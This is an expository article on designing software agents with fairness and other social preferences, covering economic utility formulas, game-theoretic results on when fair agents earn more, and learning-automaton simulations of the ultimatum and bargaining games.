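# Software agents that act on fairness and concern for others

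## What it means to give an agent social preferences

A software agent is a program that chooses actions by itself, often for a person or organisation, called its principal. Such programs bid in auctions, bargain over prices, divide up storage space and steer cars. An agent's payoff is whatever its choices earn, whether money, points or waiting time saved. An agent has social preferences when its choices depend on what others receive or how they have behaved, as well as on its own payoff. Economists developed the idea to describe people, and designers of agents have since adopted their formulas.

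Most designers leave social preferences out. *Fairness in multi-agent systems* (de Jong, Tuyls and Verbeeck, 2008) traces the standard agent to classical game theory, where each player maximises its own payoff and the analyst looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing its own strategy alone. Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from trial, error and reward, also starts from self-interest. Ordinary learning agents adjust their behaviour only to collect as much reward as possible (Wei, Ogura and colleagues, *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, 2022). Assuming self-interest is also convenient, because the designer doesn't have to decide whose welfare counts and how much.

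Economists had another reason for caution. Carpenter observes in the dictionary entry *Social preferences* that if a theorist may add anything to a person's preferences, the theory can explain every behaviour by assuming that people like it, and so it explains nothing. A model of social preferences therefore had to account for behaviour in several games using a few fixed weights. Four games recur in this literature.

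### Four games

In the dictator game, one player receives a sum of money and decides how much to pass to a second player, who has no say. A self-interested dictator keeps everything. Carpenter reports that many people pass something on, although the amounts vary with how the experimenter presents the game.

In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money, and a responder accepts the division or refuses it, in which case both get nothing. A self-interested responder takes any positive amount, so a self-interested proposer offers the smallest amount possible. People hardly ever play this way. De Jong and colleagues report that, across many experiments, the average offer is about 40% and responders reject about 16% of proposals. Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), consider it a robust fact that almost nobody offers less than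 a fifth or more than half. Fehr and Fischbacher, in *Why Social Preferences Matter* (2002), report that responders refuse offers below a fifth with a probability of 0.4 to 0.6, and describe the pattern as fairly stable across developed countries. Studies of small-scale societies have found different numbers, though the self-interested outcome is rare there too.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In the version de Jong and colleagues use, mutual cooperation earns each player 5 and mutual defection earns each 1, while a lone defector gets 10 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, so two self-interested players end up with 1 each. Van Leeuwen and Alger (2021), in *Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions*, had people play versions in which one player moves first and the other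 sees the move before answering. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, tabulate the choices of the 112 subjects. Most subjects in this game behaved much as self-interest predicts. On average, 30% cooperated as first movers, 31% cooperated after the other player had cooperated, and 6% cooperated after a defection. The payoffs mattered a good deal, as only 18% cooperated as first movers when mutual cooperation paid 45 and lone defection paid 90, compared with 43% when the figures were 75 and 80.

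The public goods game extends the dilemma to a group. Each player puts some of an endowment into a common pool, the experimenter multiplies the pool, usually by three, and all players share the result equally. Suppose four players hold 10 each. Each ends with 30 if all contribute everything, and keeps 10 if nobody contributes. But one player who holds back while the other three contribute everything ends with 32.5, so self-interested players contribute nothing. Many people contribute at first, but contributions fall over repeated rounds as players notice that free riders earn more. If players can pay to punish free riders, contributions hold up. In one experiment that Carpenter describes, about half of the participants were conditional cooperators, who gave more when others did.

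### Writing concern for others as a formula

Each formula below turns a division of payoffs into one number, the agent's utility, and the agent picks the action with the highest utility. In each formula, x is the agent's own payoff and y is the other player's. The running example divides 100 points into 70 and 30 and uses illustrative weights.

Fehr and Schmidt gave inequity aversion its usual form:

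U = x − α · max(y − x, 0) − β · max(x − y, 0)

The weight α measures envy, the dislike of being behind, and β measures guilt, the dislike of being ahead. With more than two players, the agent compares itself with each of the others and averages the gaps. Fehr and Schmidt assume that guilt never exceeds envy and that β lies between 0 and 1. At β = 0.5, a player who is ahead does not care whether he keeps a dollar or gives it to the other player. At β = 1, he would throw a dollar away to narrow the gap, which they consider implausible. α has no upper limit, and at α = 4 a player who is behind will give up a dollar to cost the other player $1.25.

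With an envy weight of 0.5 and a guilt weight of 0.25, the agent with 70 points has a utility of 70 − 0.25 × 40 = 60, and the agent with 30 has 30 − 0.5 × 40 = 10. An equal split gives each agent 50, so the better-off agent still prefers the uneven division. It would prefer the equal split only if its guilt weight exceeded 0.5. If the worse-off agent's envy weight were above 0.75, its utility would fall below zero and it would do better to use a veto.

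There are no agreed human weights for a designer to use. The averages that Lu and colleagues take from van Leeuwen and Alger's experiment are 0.16 for envy and 0.24 for guilt, but Fehr and Schmidt assume the opposite order. Averages also hide differences between people. In a 2021 draft, van Leeuwen and Alger sorted their subjects into one type that disliked inequality and another that enjoyed being ahead. In the published version, they describe two or three types, who dislike being ahead, being behind, or both.

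Sympathy is simpler. The agent gives the other player's payoff a fixed positive weight s:

U = (1 − s) · x + s · y

With s = 0.25, the side with 70 points has a utility of 60, the same as with a guilt weight of 0.25, because the two formulas are equivalent for an agent that is ahead. They differ for the agent that is behind, whose utility is 0.75 × 30 + 0.25 × 70 = 40 under sympathy, against 10 under envy. A purely sympathetic agent values the other side's gains however unequal the division, so it never gives up points to punish anyone. Fehr and Fischbacher conclude that this kind of altruism cannot explain why people do.

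Wei and colleagues combine sympathy with a taste for equality in one expression:

U = (a · xʳ + (1 − a) · yʳ)^(1/r)

Here a is the weight on the agent's own payoff, and r, which is at most 1, controls the concern for equality. At r = 1 the expression is a plain weighted sum. As r falls, the smaller payoff counts for more, and in the limit only the smaller payoff matters. With equal weights, the 70/30 split is worth 50 at r = 1, 42 at r = −1 and close to 30 when r is very negative, while an equal split is always worth 50. Strictly, an agent ignores inequality at r = 1, not at r = 0 as Wei and colleagues state, because the uneven split is worth only about 46 when r is near zero.

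People care how a division came about, which none of these formulas takes into account. Carpenter describes an experiment in which responders rejected a proposer's demand for eight dollars of ten almost five times as often when the alternative was an equal split as when the alternative was to take all ten. Models of reciprocity capture this. In Charness and Rabin's version, which Carpenter sets out, the agent again takes a weighted sum of the two payoffs, but the weight on the other player's payoff depends on whether the agent is ahead or behind, and it drops if the other player has misbehaved. Suppose the weight is zero in both positions and misbehaviour lowers it by 0.5. If a computer drew a 70/30 split at random, the worse-off agent's utility is 30. If a greedy proposer chose it, the utility is 1.5 × 30 − 0.5 × 70 = 10. This added realism requires the designer to define misbehaviour and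 the agent to detect it.

A Kantian preference applies to strategies, not to individual splits. The agent's utility is (1 − κ) times the payoff it expects, plus κ times the payoff it would get if the other player followed the same strategy. To apply this, van Leeuwen and Alger gave each subject an equal chance of being proposer or responder. If both players keep 70 of 100 when proposing and accept 30 when responding, each averages 50, the same as if they always split evenly. The Kantian term therefore gives the agent no reason to divide a fixed sum evenly, but it does give a reason not to refuse an offer, since both players get nothing if their strategy is to offer 30 and refuse 30.

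In the prisoner's dilemma, the same term favours cooperation, because each player earns 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. With the payoffs above, an agent that is certain its partner will defect still cooperates once κ passes 0.2. A reciprocal agent would defect. Sympathy is harder to tell apart from a Kantian concern, and van Leeuwen and Alger show that the dictator game cannot separate the two, because both lead the dictator to give either everything or nothing. If the experimenter multiplies each gift by m, a Kantian dictator gives everything when κ exceeds 1/m, and a sympathetic one does so when s/(1 − s) exceeds 1/m.

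Social value orientation expresses the trade-off as an angle. Griesinger and colleagues proposed the geometry, which *RACE-SM* (2024), a work on self-driving cars that merge onto motorways, puts to use. Plot the agent's own payoff on the horizontal axis and the other's on the vertical; the angle from the horizontal shows how the agent weighs the two. *Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation* (2022) has the formula in a form that a learning agent can use:

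U = x · cos θ + y · sin θ

At 0° only the agent's own payoff counts, at 45° both count equally, and at 90° only the other's counts. An angle of about 18.4° has the same ratio of weights as s = 0.25. It gives the larger share a utility of 75.9 and an equal split 63.2. Both are higher than under sympathy, but the ranking is the same. *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020) instead gives the agent its own reward minus a penalty for deviating from a target angle. For the better-off agent, the 70/30 split is at about 23.2°. With a target of 45° and a penalty of one point per degree, its utility is 70 − 21.8 = 48.2, just below the 50 of an equal split. That agent behaves more like an inequity-averse one than a sympathetic one. Both papers use the term social value orientation, so readers need to check which formula the angle belongs to.

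The table collects the results. Only numbers in the same row are comparable, because each formula has its own scale.

| Preference | Weights | Agent has 70 | Agent has 30 | Equal split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | none | 70 | 30 | 50 |
| Inequity aversion | envy 0.5, guilt 0.25 | 60 | 10 | 50 |
| Sympathy | 0.25 | 60 | 40 | 50 |
| Sympathy with equality | equal weights, r = −1 | 42 | 42 | 50 |
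| Reciprocity | drop of 0.5 after a greedy proposal | 70 | 10 | 50 |
| Angle, weighted payoffs | 18.4° | 75.9 | 50.6 | 63.2 |
| Angle, penalty for missing target | 45°, one point per degree | 48.2 | 8.2 | 50 |

### Three designs that produce the same offer

An agent in the ultimatum game might offer 45 points out of 100 for different reasons. It may hold one of the preferences above and value the responder's payoff. It may be imitating people, who offer about that much, because its designers trained it on records of human play. Or it may be self-interested and have worked out that responders veto low offers. Carpenter calls human players of this last sort "selfish, but astute".

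Lu and colleagues distinguish sharply between giving an agent preferences and training it to imitate people. They start from a stated utility function, solve for the best choices under it, and train a language model on those choices. They contrast this with Centaur, a model that Binz and colleagues trained on a large body of human behavioural data to predict what people do. An imitator reproduces whatever mixture of kindness, spite and confusion its data contain, and nobody has to specify its preferences. The two approaches can overlap, though. De Jong, Tuyls and Verbeeck put the Fehr–Schmidt formula into learning agents and judged them by how closely they matched human play.

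A dictator game removes the veto, which helps to separate the designs. The self-interested agent's offer falls to nothing, while an imitator gives whatever people gave in its data. People seem to have mixed motives. Fehr and Fischbacher cite a comparison by Forsythe and colleagues in which offers were substantially higher with the veto than without it, but Carpenter points to experiments with non-students in which behaviour was indistinguishable with and without the veto.

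The dictator game does not always distinguish a Fehr–Schmidt agent from a self-interested one, however. Because the Fehr–Schmidt formula is linear, an agent with a guilt weight below 0.5 gives nothing when each point it gives up is worth one point to the recipient. If each point is instead worth five to the recipient, giving one point narrows the gap by six. With a guilt weight of 0.25, that reduction is worth 1.5 points to the agent, more than the point it gives up, so it starts to give. A self-interested agent still gives nothing, and an imitator's response depends on whether its data contained anything similar.

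Fehr and Fischbacher distinguish reciprocity from the cooperation of players who expect to meet again and want future favours, because reciprocal people reward and punish even when they can gain nothing by it. They say the vast majority of subjects understand the difference between a single encounter and a repeated one, in answer to sceptics who suggest that subjects merely carry habits from lasting relationships into the laboratory. A self-interested agent stays fair only while somebody can penalise unfairness. Many people can, and Fehr and Fischbacher argue that the presence of reciprocal people often changes the incentives so much that selfish ones cooperate too.

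### Why build a fair agent, and why not

The most common reason to give an agent social preferences is that people reject unfair treatment, so an agent that ignores this will fail at its own task. *Artificial agents learning human fairness* (De Jong, Tuyls and Verbeeck, 2008) makes this argument about agents that bargain with people or on their behalf. The ultimatum game results lend it some support. If responders refuse very low offers with probability 0.4 to 0.6, a proposer that tries to keep 85 of 100 points can expect between 34 and 51, at best about what an equal split would bring.

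Other data suggest that a greedy proposer can do well. In van Leeuwen and Alger's version of the game, a refusal left both players with 10 points instead of nothing. According to the figures in Lu and colleagues, 96% of subjects would accept 30 points against the proposer's 70, and 81% would accept 15 against 85, although by refusing they would have given up only 5 points. A proposer that kept 85 could therefore expect about 71. How strongly the threat of rejection pushes an agent toward fair offers depends on the people it meets and on how much they lose by refusing. Even where the threat works, it is no reason to give the agent social preferences, because a self-interested agent with a good model of people will behave fairly anyway.

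Another argument is that if people care about fairness, an agent that acts for them should choose as they would. De Jong and colleagues encountered this problem while designing a system to fetch goods for customers. They asked 50 staff and students where a robot should wait between two pickup points, one receiving 60% of requests and the other 40%. Waiting at the busier point minimises the average delay, but 45 of the 50 put the robot somewhere else, mostly between that point and the middle. This suggests that people do care about fairness, but respondents were told to make sure that "all customers will be satisfied", which encourages a compromise.

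A larger survey by the same authors, with 160 usable replies, shows that a principal's sense of fairness would be hard to copy with fixed weights. Respondents who were asked to divide 10 euros with an equally wealthy stranger offered 45% on average. They offered around 65% to someone ten times poorer and around 30% to someone ten times richer. When the imaginary sum rose to 100,000 euros, the average offer to an equal fell to about 25%. De Jong and colleagues therefore add a priority for each player to the formula. The stronger a player's claim, the less that player's payoff counts, so an unequal division can be rated as fair. The agent then needs information about everyone's priority. It would also need information about its own principal's preferences, because the experiments repeatedly find a substantial minority of people who are simply selfish, and an agent that represented one of them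 faithfully would be selfish too.

The last of the usual reasons for giving agents social preferences is that self-interested agents in a social dilemma can all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Wei and colleagues and others who train many agents together add social preferences to the reward for this reason. De Jong and colleagues give the example of the traveller's dilemma, in which two travellers claim compensation for lost luggage, up to 100 dollars. The airline pays both of them the lower claim, plus 2 dollars to whoever made it and minus 2 dollars to the other. Each gains by claiming a dollar less than the other, so perfectly self-interested players end up claiming only 2 dollars. People claim close to the maximum and collect 90 dollars or more.

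This argument is incomplete when agents have separate owners. A group of cooperative agents does better than a group of selfish ones, but each owner would gain still more by sending a selfish agent among cooperative ones, so the owners now face the dilemma themselves. Even a majority of fair agents doesn't guarantee cooperation. Fehr and Schmidt prove that under some conditions a single selfish player can bring contributions to a public good down to zero even if everyone else cares a lot about equality, while under others a few inequity-averse players can induce a selfish majority to contribute. The outcome depends largely on whether the players can punish one another.

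The opposing view is that an agent owes its principal the best result it can get. A person who gives away 20 points in a dictator game gives up her own points, whereas an agent with the same preferences gives up its principal's, perhaps without the principal's knowledge, and to a counterparty whose own agent may not be making similar concessions. Such generosity also invites exploitation, because a sympathetic agent that never refuses an offer has no bargaining power against anyone who finds that out. Lu and colleagues partly accept this objection when they list "excessive cooperation" among the faults of the 2024 language model they retrained. Defenders of self-interested agents can add that laws, market rules and the principal's own instructions also protect fairness, by constraining an agent without changing its preferences.

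An agent's duty to its principal does not by itself require self-interest, because the best result for a principal who cares about others may not be the largest payoff. If she would rather take 50 points than leave someone else with 30, an agent that gets her 70 has served her badly. The two sides have little to argue about when the principal has said what she wants, but they disagree about how an agent should act when she has said nothing, and whether its designer may then give up some of her payoff to benefit other people.

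## Theory: when a fair agent does better than a self-interested one

An agent with social preferences maximises a utility that includes envy or guilt, but its principal receives only the points it earns. For a designer who cares only about points, a fair agent is better than a self-interested one only if it earns more. Sometimes it does, usually because of how other players respond to it.

### The smallest share a responder accepts

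Suppose that the proposer in an ultimatum game offers a share x, less than half, to a responder with envy weight α. If the responder accepts, the proposer keeps 1 − x and is ahead by 1 − 2x, so the responder's utility is x − α(1 − 2x). If it refuses, both get nothing and its utility is zero. It therefore accepts when

x ≥ α / (1 + 2α)

At α = 0.6, an example value from de Jong and colleagues, the threshold is 0.6/2.2, or about 27%. The average human envy weight of 0.16 gives 12%, and a weight of 4 gives 44%. The threshold stays below half however large the envy weight is. Guilt doesn't affect it, because a responder with less than half is never ahead.

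A self-interested proposer who knows that the responder's envy weight α is 0.6 offers 27.3 points out of 100 and keeps 72.7. The responder would reject a lower offer, leaving the proposer with nothing, and a higher offer would give away more than necessary. The proposer would offer a self-interested responder the smallest amount possible, so envy gains the responder's principal about 27 points without the responder having to refuse anything. Guilt does not benefit the proposer's principal. A proposer with a guilt weight below 0.5 makes the same offer as a self-interested one, and a proposer with a higher weight offers half, which leaves its principal with 22.7 fewer points.

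Envy protects a responder less in a larger group. De Jong and colleagues also analyse a game in which several agents take portions of the pie in turn and the last gets what remains. With n agents, the worst-off one accepts any share of at least α/(αn + n − 1). When α = 0.6, this minimum is about 27% of the pie for two agents, slightly more than half of an equal share, and about 16% for three agents, slightly less than half of an equal share.

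Suppose that a fraction q of responders have an envy weight of 0.6, the rest are self-interested, and the proposer cannot tell them apart. An offer of 27.3 points earns the proposer 72.7 for certain, while an offer of almost nothing earns about 100 × (1 − q) on average. The proposer makes the higher offer only if envious responders are more than 27.3% of the population. In that case, self-interested responders also receive 27.3 points because of the others' envy. If envious responders are less common than that, they reject the low offer and get nothing.

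### When a greedy offer pays

In van Leeuwen and Alger's game, 81% of subjects accepted when the proposer kept 85 of 100 points, and a refusal left both players with 10. A proposer who kept 85 could therefore expect about 71 points (0.81 × 85 + 0.19 × 10), against 50 for an equal split.

Even so, Lu and colleagues report that 60% of subjects proposed the equal split. Fear of refusal doesn't obviously explain this, because subjects on average expected 72% of responders to accept the unequal offer. At that rate the unequal offer would earn an average of 64 points, and it earns more than the equal split as long as more than 53% accept. Some of the fair proposers may have been much more pessimistic than the average. Guilt could also explain their choice, since a subject with the average expectation would prefer the equal split if their guilt weight were above about 0.28. A self-interested agent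 with accurate beliefs would have earned about 21 points more per proposal than the fair proposers did.

Each player keeps 10 points after a refusal, which makes the responder more willing to refuse. If it accepts 15 points, it gains only 5 and ends up 70 behind the proposer, so it refuses if its envy weight exceeds 5/70, or about 0.07. If a refusal left both with nothing, as in the usual game, the responder would gain 15 by accepting and would refuse only if its weight exceeded 15/70, or about 0.21. A responder with the average weight of 0.16 would therefore refuse the offer in van Leeuwen and Alger's game but accept it in the usual one. The greedy proposer loses more from each refusal in the usual game, but at the same acceptance rate it would still expect 68.85 points.

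The data fit this prediction poorly. Most subjects accepted an offer that, based on the average weight, they should have refused. Fehr and Fischbacher summarise experiments in which a refusal leaves both players with nothing. The formula implies that people should refuse very low offers less often in these experiments than van Leeuwen and Alger's subjects did, but they refused them more often. Different subjects and procedures may explain this. Still, a designer who calculates the threshold from an average weight could badly misjudge what people will accept.

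### A prisoner's dilemma between fair agents

In this version of the game, players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. The table shows these scores adjusted for inequity aversion.

| Own move | Partner's move | Points | Utility | Utility at α = β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | 3 | 3 |
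| Defect | Cooperate | 5 | 5 − 5β | 2 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 0 | −5α | −3 |
| Defect | Defect | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the partner cooperates, the agent prefers to cooperate when 3 > 5 − 5β, which means its guilt weight β must be above 0.4. For two such agents, mutual cooperation is a Nash equilibrium, which it never is for self-interested agents. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, however large the guilt weight, because guilt applies only to being ahead and an agent that cooperates alone is behind. Each agent therefore prefers to match the other's choice, but has to predict what it will be.

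Let p be the probability that the partner cooperates. With both weights at 0.6, cooperating is worth 3p − 3(1 − p) = 6p − 3, and defecting is worth 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p. The agent cooperates only if p is above 0.8. Much of this caution comes from envy, since an agent with the same guilt weight and no envy would cooperate if p were above 0.5. The envy weight that earned the responder 27 points in the ultimatum game is therefore a handicap here, and a designer who has to choose one set of weights for every game must balance the two effects.

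Whether agents can recognise one another matters even more. One example is a population in which 90% of agents are fair, with both weights at 0.6, and 10% are self-interested. If no agent can tell the two types apart, the fair agents can all cooperate, and each averages 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 points, while a self-interested agent averages 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6. If every agent can see its partner's type, fair agents cooperate with each other and defect against the rest, so they average 2.8 points and the self-interested agents get 1.

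### Visible preferences as a commitment

Economists have known at least since Schelling's work of 1960 that a player can gain by committing itself to act against its own interest. A proposer that knows a responder is self-interested will ignore its threat to refuse an offer of 20 points, because the responder would accept the offer anyway. The same threat is credible from an envious responder, which would actually refuse. A designer who wants only to maximize points may therefore do best to give the agent a different objective, provided that other players can see what that objective is.

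Conitzer (2019) observed in *Designing Preferences, Beliefs, and Identities for Artificial Intelligence* that economists usually take preferences as given, whereas the designer of an AI system has to specify them. The paper set out a research agenda around such choices. Conitzer added that whoever designs the algorithm "has a strong form of commitment power and might as well use it". Designers of security systems already did so by computing the best randomised strategy to commit to in advance.

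In 1992, Güth and Yaari developed the indirect evolutionary approach, a way of testing which commitments last. Each player in a large population has a set of preferences, called its type, and acts on them. However, only the points it earns determine how quickly its type spreads. With software, this could happen if owners replaced agents that earn little with copies of agents that earn more. Güth and Yaari applied the approach to the ultimatum game and found that players who refuse small offers can displace self-interested ones. Torsell stresses in *Egalitarianism and Evolution* that this result depends on players being able to observe their partner's type.

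When agents can see each other's preferences, evolution favours some kinds of fairness more than others. Güth and Napel (2006), in *Inequality Aversion in a Variety of Games*, let a population with visible preferences play both the ultimatum game and the dictator game. When the aversions to being behind and to being ahead could evolve separately, aversion to being behind grew until ultimatum proposers offered half, while aversion to being ahead shrank until it no longer affected behaviour, and dictators kept everything. Güth and Napel also tied the two aversions together, so that an agent could not have one without the other. In one version of that model, dictators gave something away only when the ultimatum game made up more than about 80% of encounters.

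They then added a third player to the ultimatum game, who could receive a share but had no veto. In the long run the proposer and the responder split the pie equally and the third player got nothing. Preferences that spread because they work as commitments protect whoever holds them, but people with no power to refuse cannot count on any benefit.

Guilt can also benefit an agent in games where another player has to trust it first. Suppose the players in the prisoner's dilemma above move in turn, and a self-interested agent goes first. If it can see that its partner has a guilt weight above 0.4, it cooperates, because the partner will cooperate in return, and both earn 3. With a self-interested partner it would defect and both would earn 1, so the second mover's guilt gains its principal 2 points.

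Software can make such commitments without having social preferences. Conitzer points to research on agents that read each other's code and on commitments that depend on what others commit to. For example, a program could cooperate with exact copies of itself and defect against everything else. Two copies would then earn 3 points each in the prisoner's dilemma. A designer who can publish code that others can verify may prefer this rule because it never cooperates with a defector, but it also defects against a fair agent written by someone else.

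Commitment can also lead an agent to do harm. Conitzer imagines a perfect predictor who will pay an agent $100 if it would otherwise do something disastrous to everyone, as bad as losing $1,000. Functional decision theory, under which agents generally act as they would have committed themselves to act, recommends causing the disaster even when the agent learns of the offer too late to be paid. Conitzer finds this recommendation unacceptable. An envious responder uses the same mechanism on a small scale when it threatens both sides with a loss in order to be paid.

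### When others cannot see an agent's preferences

An obvious objection to the commitment argument is that preferences can be hidden or faked. Huck and Oechssler (1998), in *The Indirect Evolutionary Approach To Explaining Fair Allocations*, doubt that players usually know their opponent's type, because every responder gains by posing as vengeful. Software owners have the same incentive, and could advertise an agent that refuses low offers while privately instructing it to accept them. Publishing the agent's code proves little unless the other side can check that the agent is running that code.

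Self-interested agents usually do better than fair ones when agents cannot see each other's preferences. In the working paper *Homo Moralis*, Alger and Weibull (2012) review earlier proofs that evolution favours self-interested players if players meet at random and their preferences are private. Torsell describes a more recent example by Kim and Lee, in which inequity aversion evolves when bargainers know each other's type, but does not reliably evolve when they are uncertain about it.

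Huck and Oechssler found an exception in small groups. In their model, a proposer offers either half or a very small amount, and every member of the group plays every other in both roles. A vengeful player who refuses an offer of 5 points out of 100 loses 5 points, while the proposer loses 95. Every other member who makes a low offer risks having this player refuse it, but the vengeful player never faces its own refusals. If the group has fewer members than the total divided by the low offer (here, 100/5 = 20), vengeful players do better than the others and spread until everyone offers half. Huck and Oechssler attribute the equal offers entirely to fear of refusal, not to any wish to be fair.

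But this would not convince most principals. The vengeful player does better than its rivals, but it would collect more points by accepting whatever it is offered, unless its presence leads the others to make fair offers. A principal who cares about points and not rank should still choose the self-interested agent. The size limit also excludes large anonymous markets, where one refusal does competitors negligible harm.

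In Torsell's own model, fair agents have a more useful advantage. Two agents each demand 2.5, 5 or 7.5 units out of 10 at the same time, and both get nothing if their demands add up to more than 10. Each pair plays fifty rounds, and in each round an agent forms its expectations from its partner's past demands and picks the best reply. Some agents are self-interested, while fair agents subtract a quarter of any gap between the two payoffs from their own, whichever agent gets more. Neither agent knows its partner's type.

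Equal splits over fifty rounds would give each agent 250 units. In the simulations, two self-interested agents averaged 228 each and two inequity-averse agents 234. In mixed pairs, the inequity-averse agent averaged 236 and its partner 223. Inequity-averse agents seldom settle for the smallest share, so unequal splits in mixed pairs usually favoured them. Two inequity-averse agents also agreed sooner, after about 3 rounds instead of 6, so they wasted less. Because inequity-averse agents earn more against both kinds of partner, they eventually take over.

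The gains are a few percent and come from a long series of rounds with the same partner. When the unequal demands were 4 and 6 instead of 2.5 and 7.5, the advantage over self-interested agents partly disappeared. But the model shows that an agent can benefit from a dislike of inequality that nobody else can see, because it makes the agent quicker to settle on demanding half and slower to accept less.

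### When like meets like

In the published *Homo Moralis*, Alger and Weibull (2013) assume that players don't know each other's preferences, but not that they meet at random. People often deal with relatives, neighbours or others who share their values, so players of a given type may be more likely than other players to meet that type. The working paper measures this difference in probability, when one of the types is very rare, with an index of assortativity. The index is 0 if players meet at random and 1 if they meet only their own type.

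Their main result is that evolution favours a Kantian preference whose weight κ equals this index. When the index is 0, this preference is plain self-interest. When the index is higher, self-interest is unstable in a wide class of games where each player's payoff depends on what the other does.

The prisoner's dilemma above shows why. If the index is 0.4, a rare cooperator among defectors meets another cooperator 40% of the time and averages 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 points. The defectors around it get about 1, so it does better than they do even though nobody can recognise it. Alger and Weibull work through the same game with 2 points added to every payoff, which doesn't change the choices. A Kantian agent always defects if κ is at most 0.25 and always cooperates if κ is at least two thirds. Between those values it randomises, and at κ = 0.4 it cooperates about 43% of the time.

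Conitzer describes two self-driving cars of the same make that pass each other. Each gains by driving aggressively whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both drove defensively. Because they run the same algorithm, they are sure to make the same choice. Conitzer writes that one may feel each should drive defensively even from a selfish point of view.

A large market share does not by itself create assortativity, though. Suppose one vendor supplies 40% of the agents in a market where agents meet at random. Its agents meet copies of themselves 40% of the time, but other vendors' agents also meet them 40% of the time, so the index of assortativity is zero. If the vendor wants the highest average payoff for its customers, it should still give 40% weight to how its agents do against their own copies, which is the Kantian formula with κ = 0.4. When all other agents defect, cooperation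 earns the vendor's customers an average of 1.2 points instead of 1. But the other vendors' customers then average 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.6, so the vendor's own customers have a strong reason to switch.

Conitzer cites a related warning by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan that people would be unlikely to buy self-driving cars that do not put their occupants first. If self-driving cars are safer than human-driven ones, selling cars that put their occupants first could save more lives, because more people would buy them.

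*Homo Moralis and Regular Altruists* gives a counterexample to Alger and Weibull's main theorem and a way to repair it. The theorem also fails if players can randomise in equilibrium or settle into different roles. If they can randomise, any stable preference leads to the same behaviour as ordinary altruism, which the previous section called sympathy. Lu and colleagues have trained language models on Kantian preferences, but evolutionary stability alone cannot justify choosing those preferences over sympathy.

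### What the proofs leave to measurement

Each result above shows that a type of agent earns more if certain conditions hold, and whether they hold depends on the market. A designer cannot learn from a proof how many counterparts will inspect an agent's code, how often the same two agents will meet again, or how strongly a marketplace sorts agents by type. Modellers can vary these numbers in simulated mixed societies, but someone still has to measure them where the agents will work. The numbers may also change once designers start to exploit them.

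The weights are uncertain too. Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2010), in *A Within-Subject Analysis of Other-Regarding Preferences*, had the same people play an ultimatum game, a dictator game, a sequential prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game. Inequity aversion had some power to predict the group's behaviour but predicted individuals' behaviour less well. A designer who has measured someone's envy in one game can't assume that the same number will set that person's threshold in another. Fairness may hardly matter in some settings. Berninghaus, Korth and Napel (2007), in *Reciprocity*, point out that selfish maximisation explains people's behaviour well in many market experiments.

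## Simulations of learning agents with fairness in their rewards

A proposer can calculate its best offer if it knows the responder's envy weight. Otherwise it has to learn by trial and error, which can fail even when a good strategy exists. Simulations can show what agents learn to do when their rewards include fairness as well as points.

### How an automaton learns what to demand

In *Artificial agents learning human fairness*, de Jong and colleagues gave the inequity-aversion formula to a very simple learner, the continuous-action learning automaton. It stores only the mean and standard deviation of a bell curve over possible demands, and has no model of the game or the other player. In the ultimatum game, a demand is how many of the 100 points the proposer wants to keep.

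In each round the automaton tries two demands, the mean of its curve and a random draw from it. The game returns a payoff for each, and the formula turns both payoffs into utilities. If the responder's utility is negative, it refuses and both sides get zero. The automaton then shifts its curve:

new mean = mean + λ · (utility of draw − utility of mean)/σ · (draw − mean)/σ

Here λ is the learning rate, set to 0.05, and σ is the standard deviation. If a draw above the mean earned more, both fractions are positive and the mean rises; if it earned less, the mean falls. The standard deviation shrinks over time, so the automaton explores widely at first and then settles.

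In the simulations, the envy weight was 0.6 and the guilt weight was 0.3, and the proposer started with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5. If the first draw is 53, the proposer ends up 6 points ahead, so its utility is 53 − 0.3 × 6 = 51.2, compared with 50 for keeping 50. The mean then rises by 0.05 × 1.2/5 × 3/5 = 0.0072. Draws further from the mean move it more, and the average step is about 0.02, so the mean needs roughly a thousand rounds to reach the responder's limit at 72.7. Each experiment lasted 10,000 rounds.

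### The cliff at the rejection point

This type of automaton reliably finds a local optimum if its feedback changes smoothly. In the ultimatum game, the proposer's utility rises steadily to about 59 as the amount it keeps increases to 72.7 points. Above that amount, the responder refuses and the proposer's utility drops abruptly to zero, so the best demand is right next to demands that earn nothing.

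Suppose the mean has reached 72.72, the standard deviation has shrunk to 0.02, and the next draw is 72.74. The reward is 59 for the mean and 0 for the draw. Dividing that difference by 0.02 makes the mean fall by 148 points to about −75, and De Jong and colleagues saw means of about minus a million.

To prevent this, they limited the first fraction in the update rule to between -1 and 1. The same unlucky draw then lowers the mean by only 0.05.

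An automaton can also get stuck when its demands are too high. If the responder refuses both of them, both earn zero, so the automaton has no basis for changing them. The designers therefore credited a demand drawn below the mean with its distance from the mean, which pushes the automaton back toward demands that the responder accepts. The automaton doesn't learn for itself that asking for less makes agreement more likely, because the designers built in that assumption, which holds in bargaining but not in every game.

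### From two agents to a hundred

In the two-player ultimatum game, the proposer kept 72.3 points on average and left 27.7, close to the theory's prediction of 72.7 and 27.3. This experiment used neither repair, and the responder followed a fixed rule instead of learning. The results varied more from run to run than in any of the other experiments, perhaps because the cliff still disturbed some runs. When the responder had no veto, the proposer kept everything, but with a guilt weight of 0.7 it offered half. Both results agree with the theory.

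The repairs became necessary when several agents learned at once. In the Nash bargaining game, players make simultaneous demands, as in Torsell's model, but can name any amount. De Jong and colleagues also let each player veto a result it found unfair. Two automata never maintained a valid agreement through a whole run with the original rule, but always did with the repaired one, averaging 48.2 points each.

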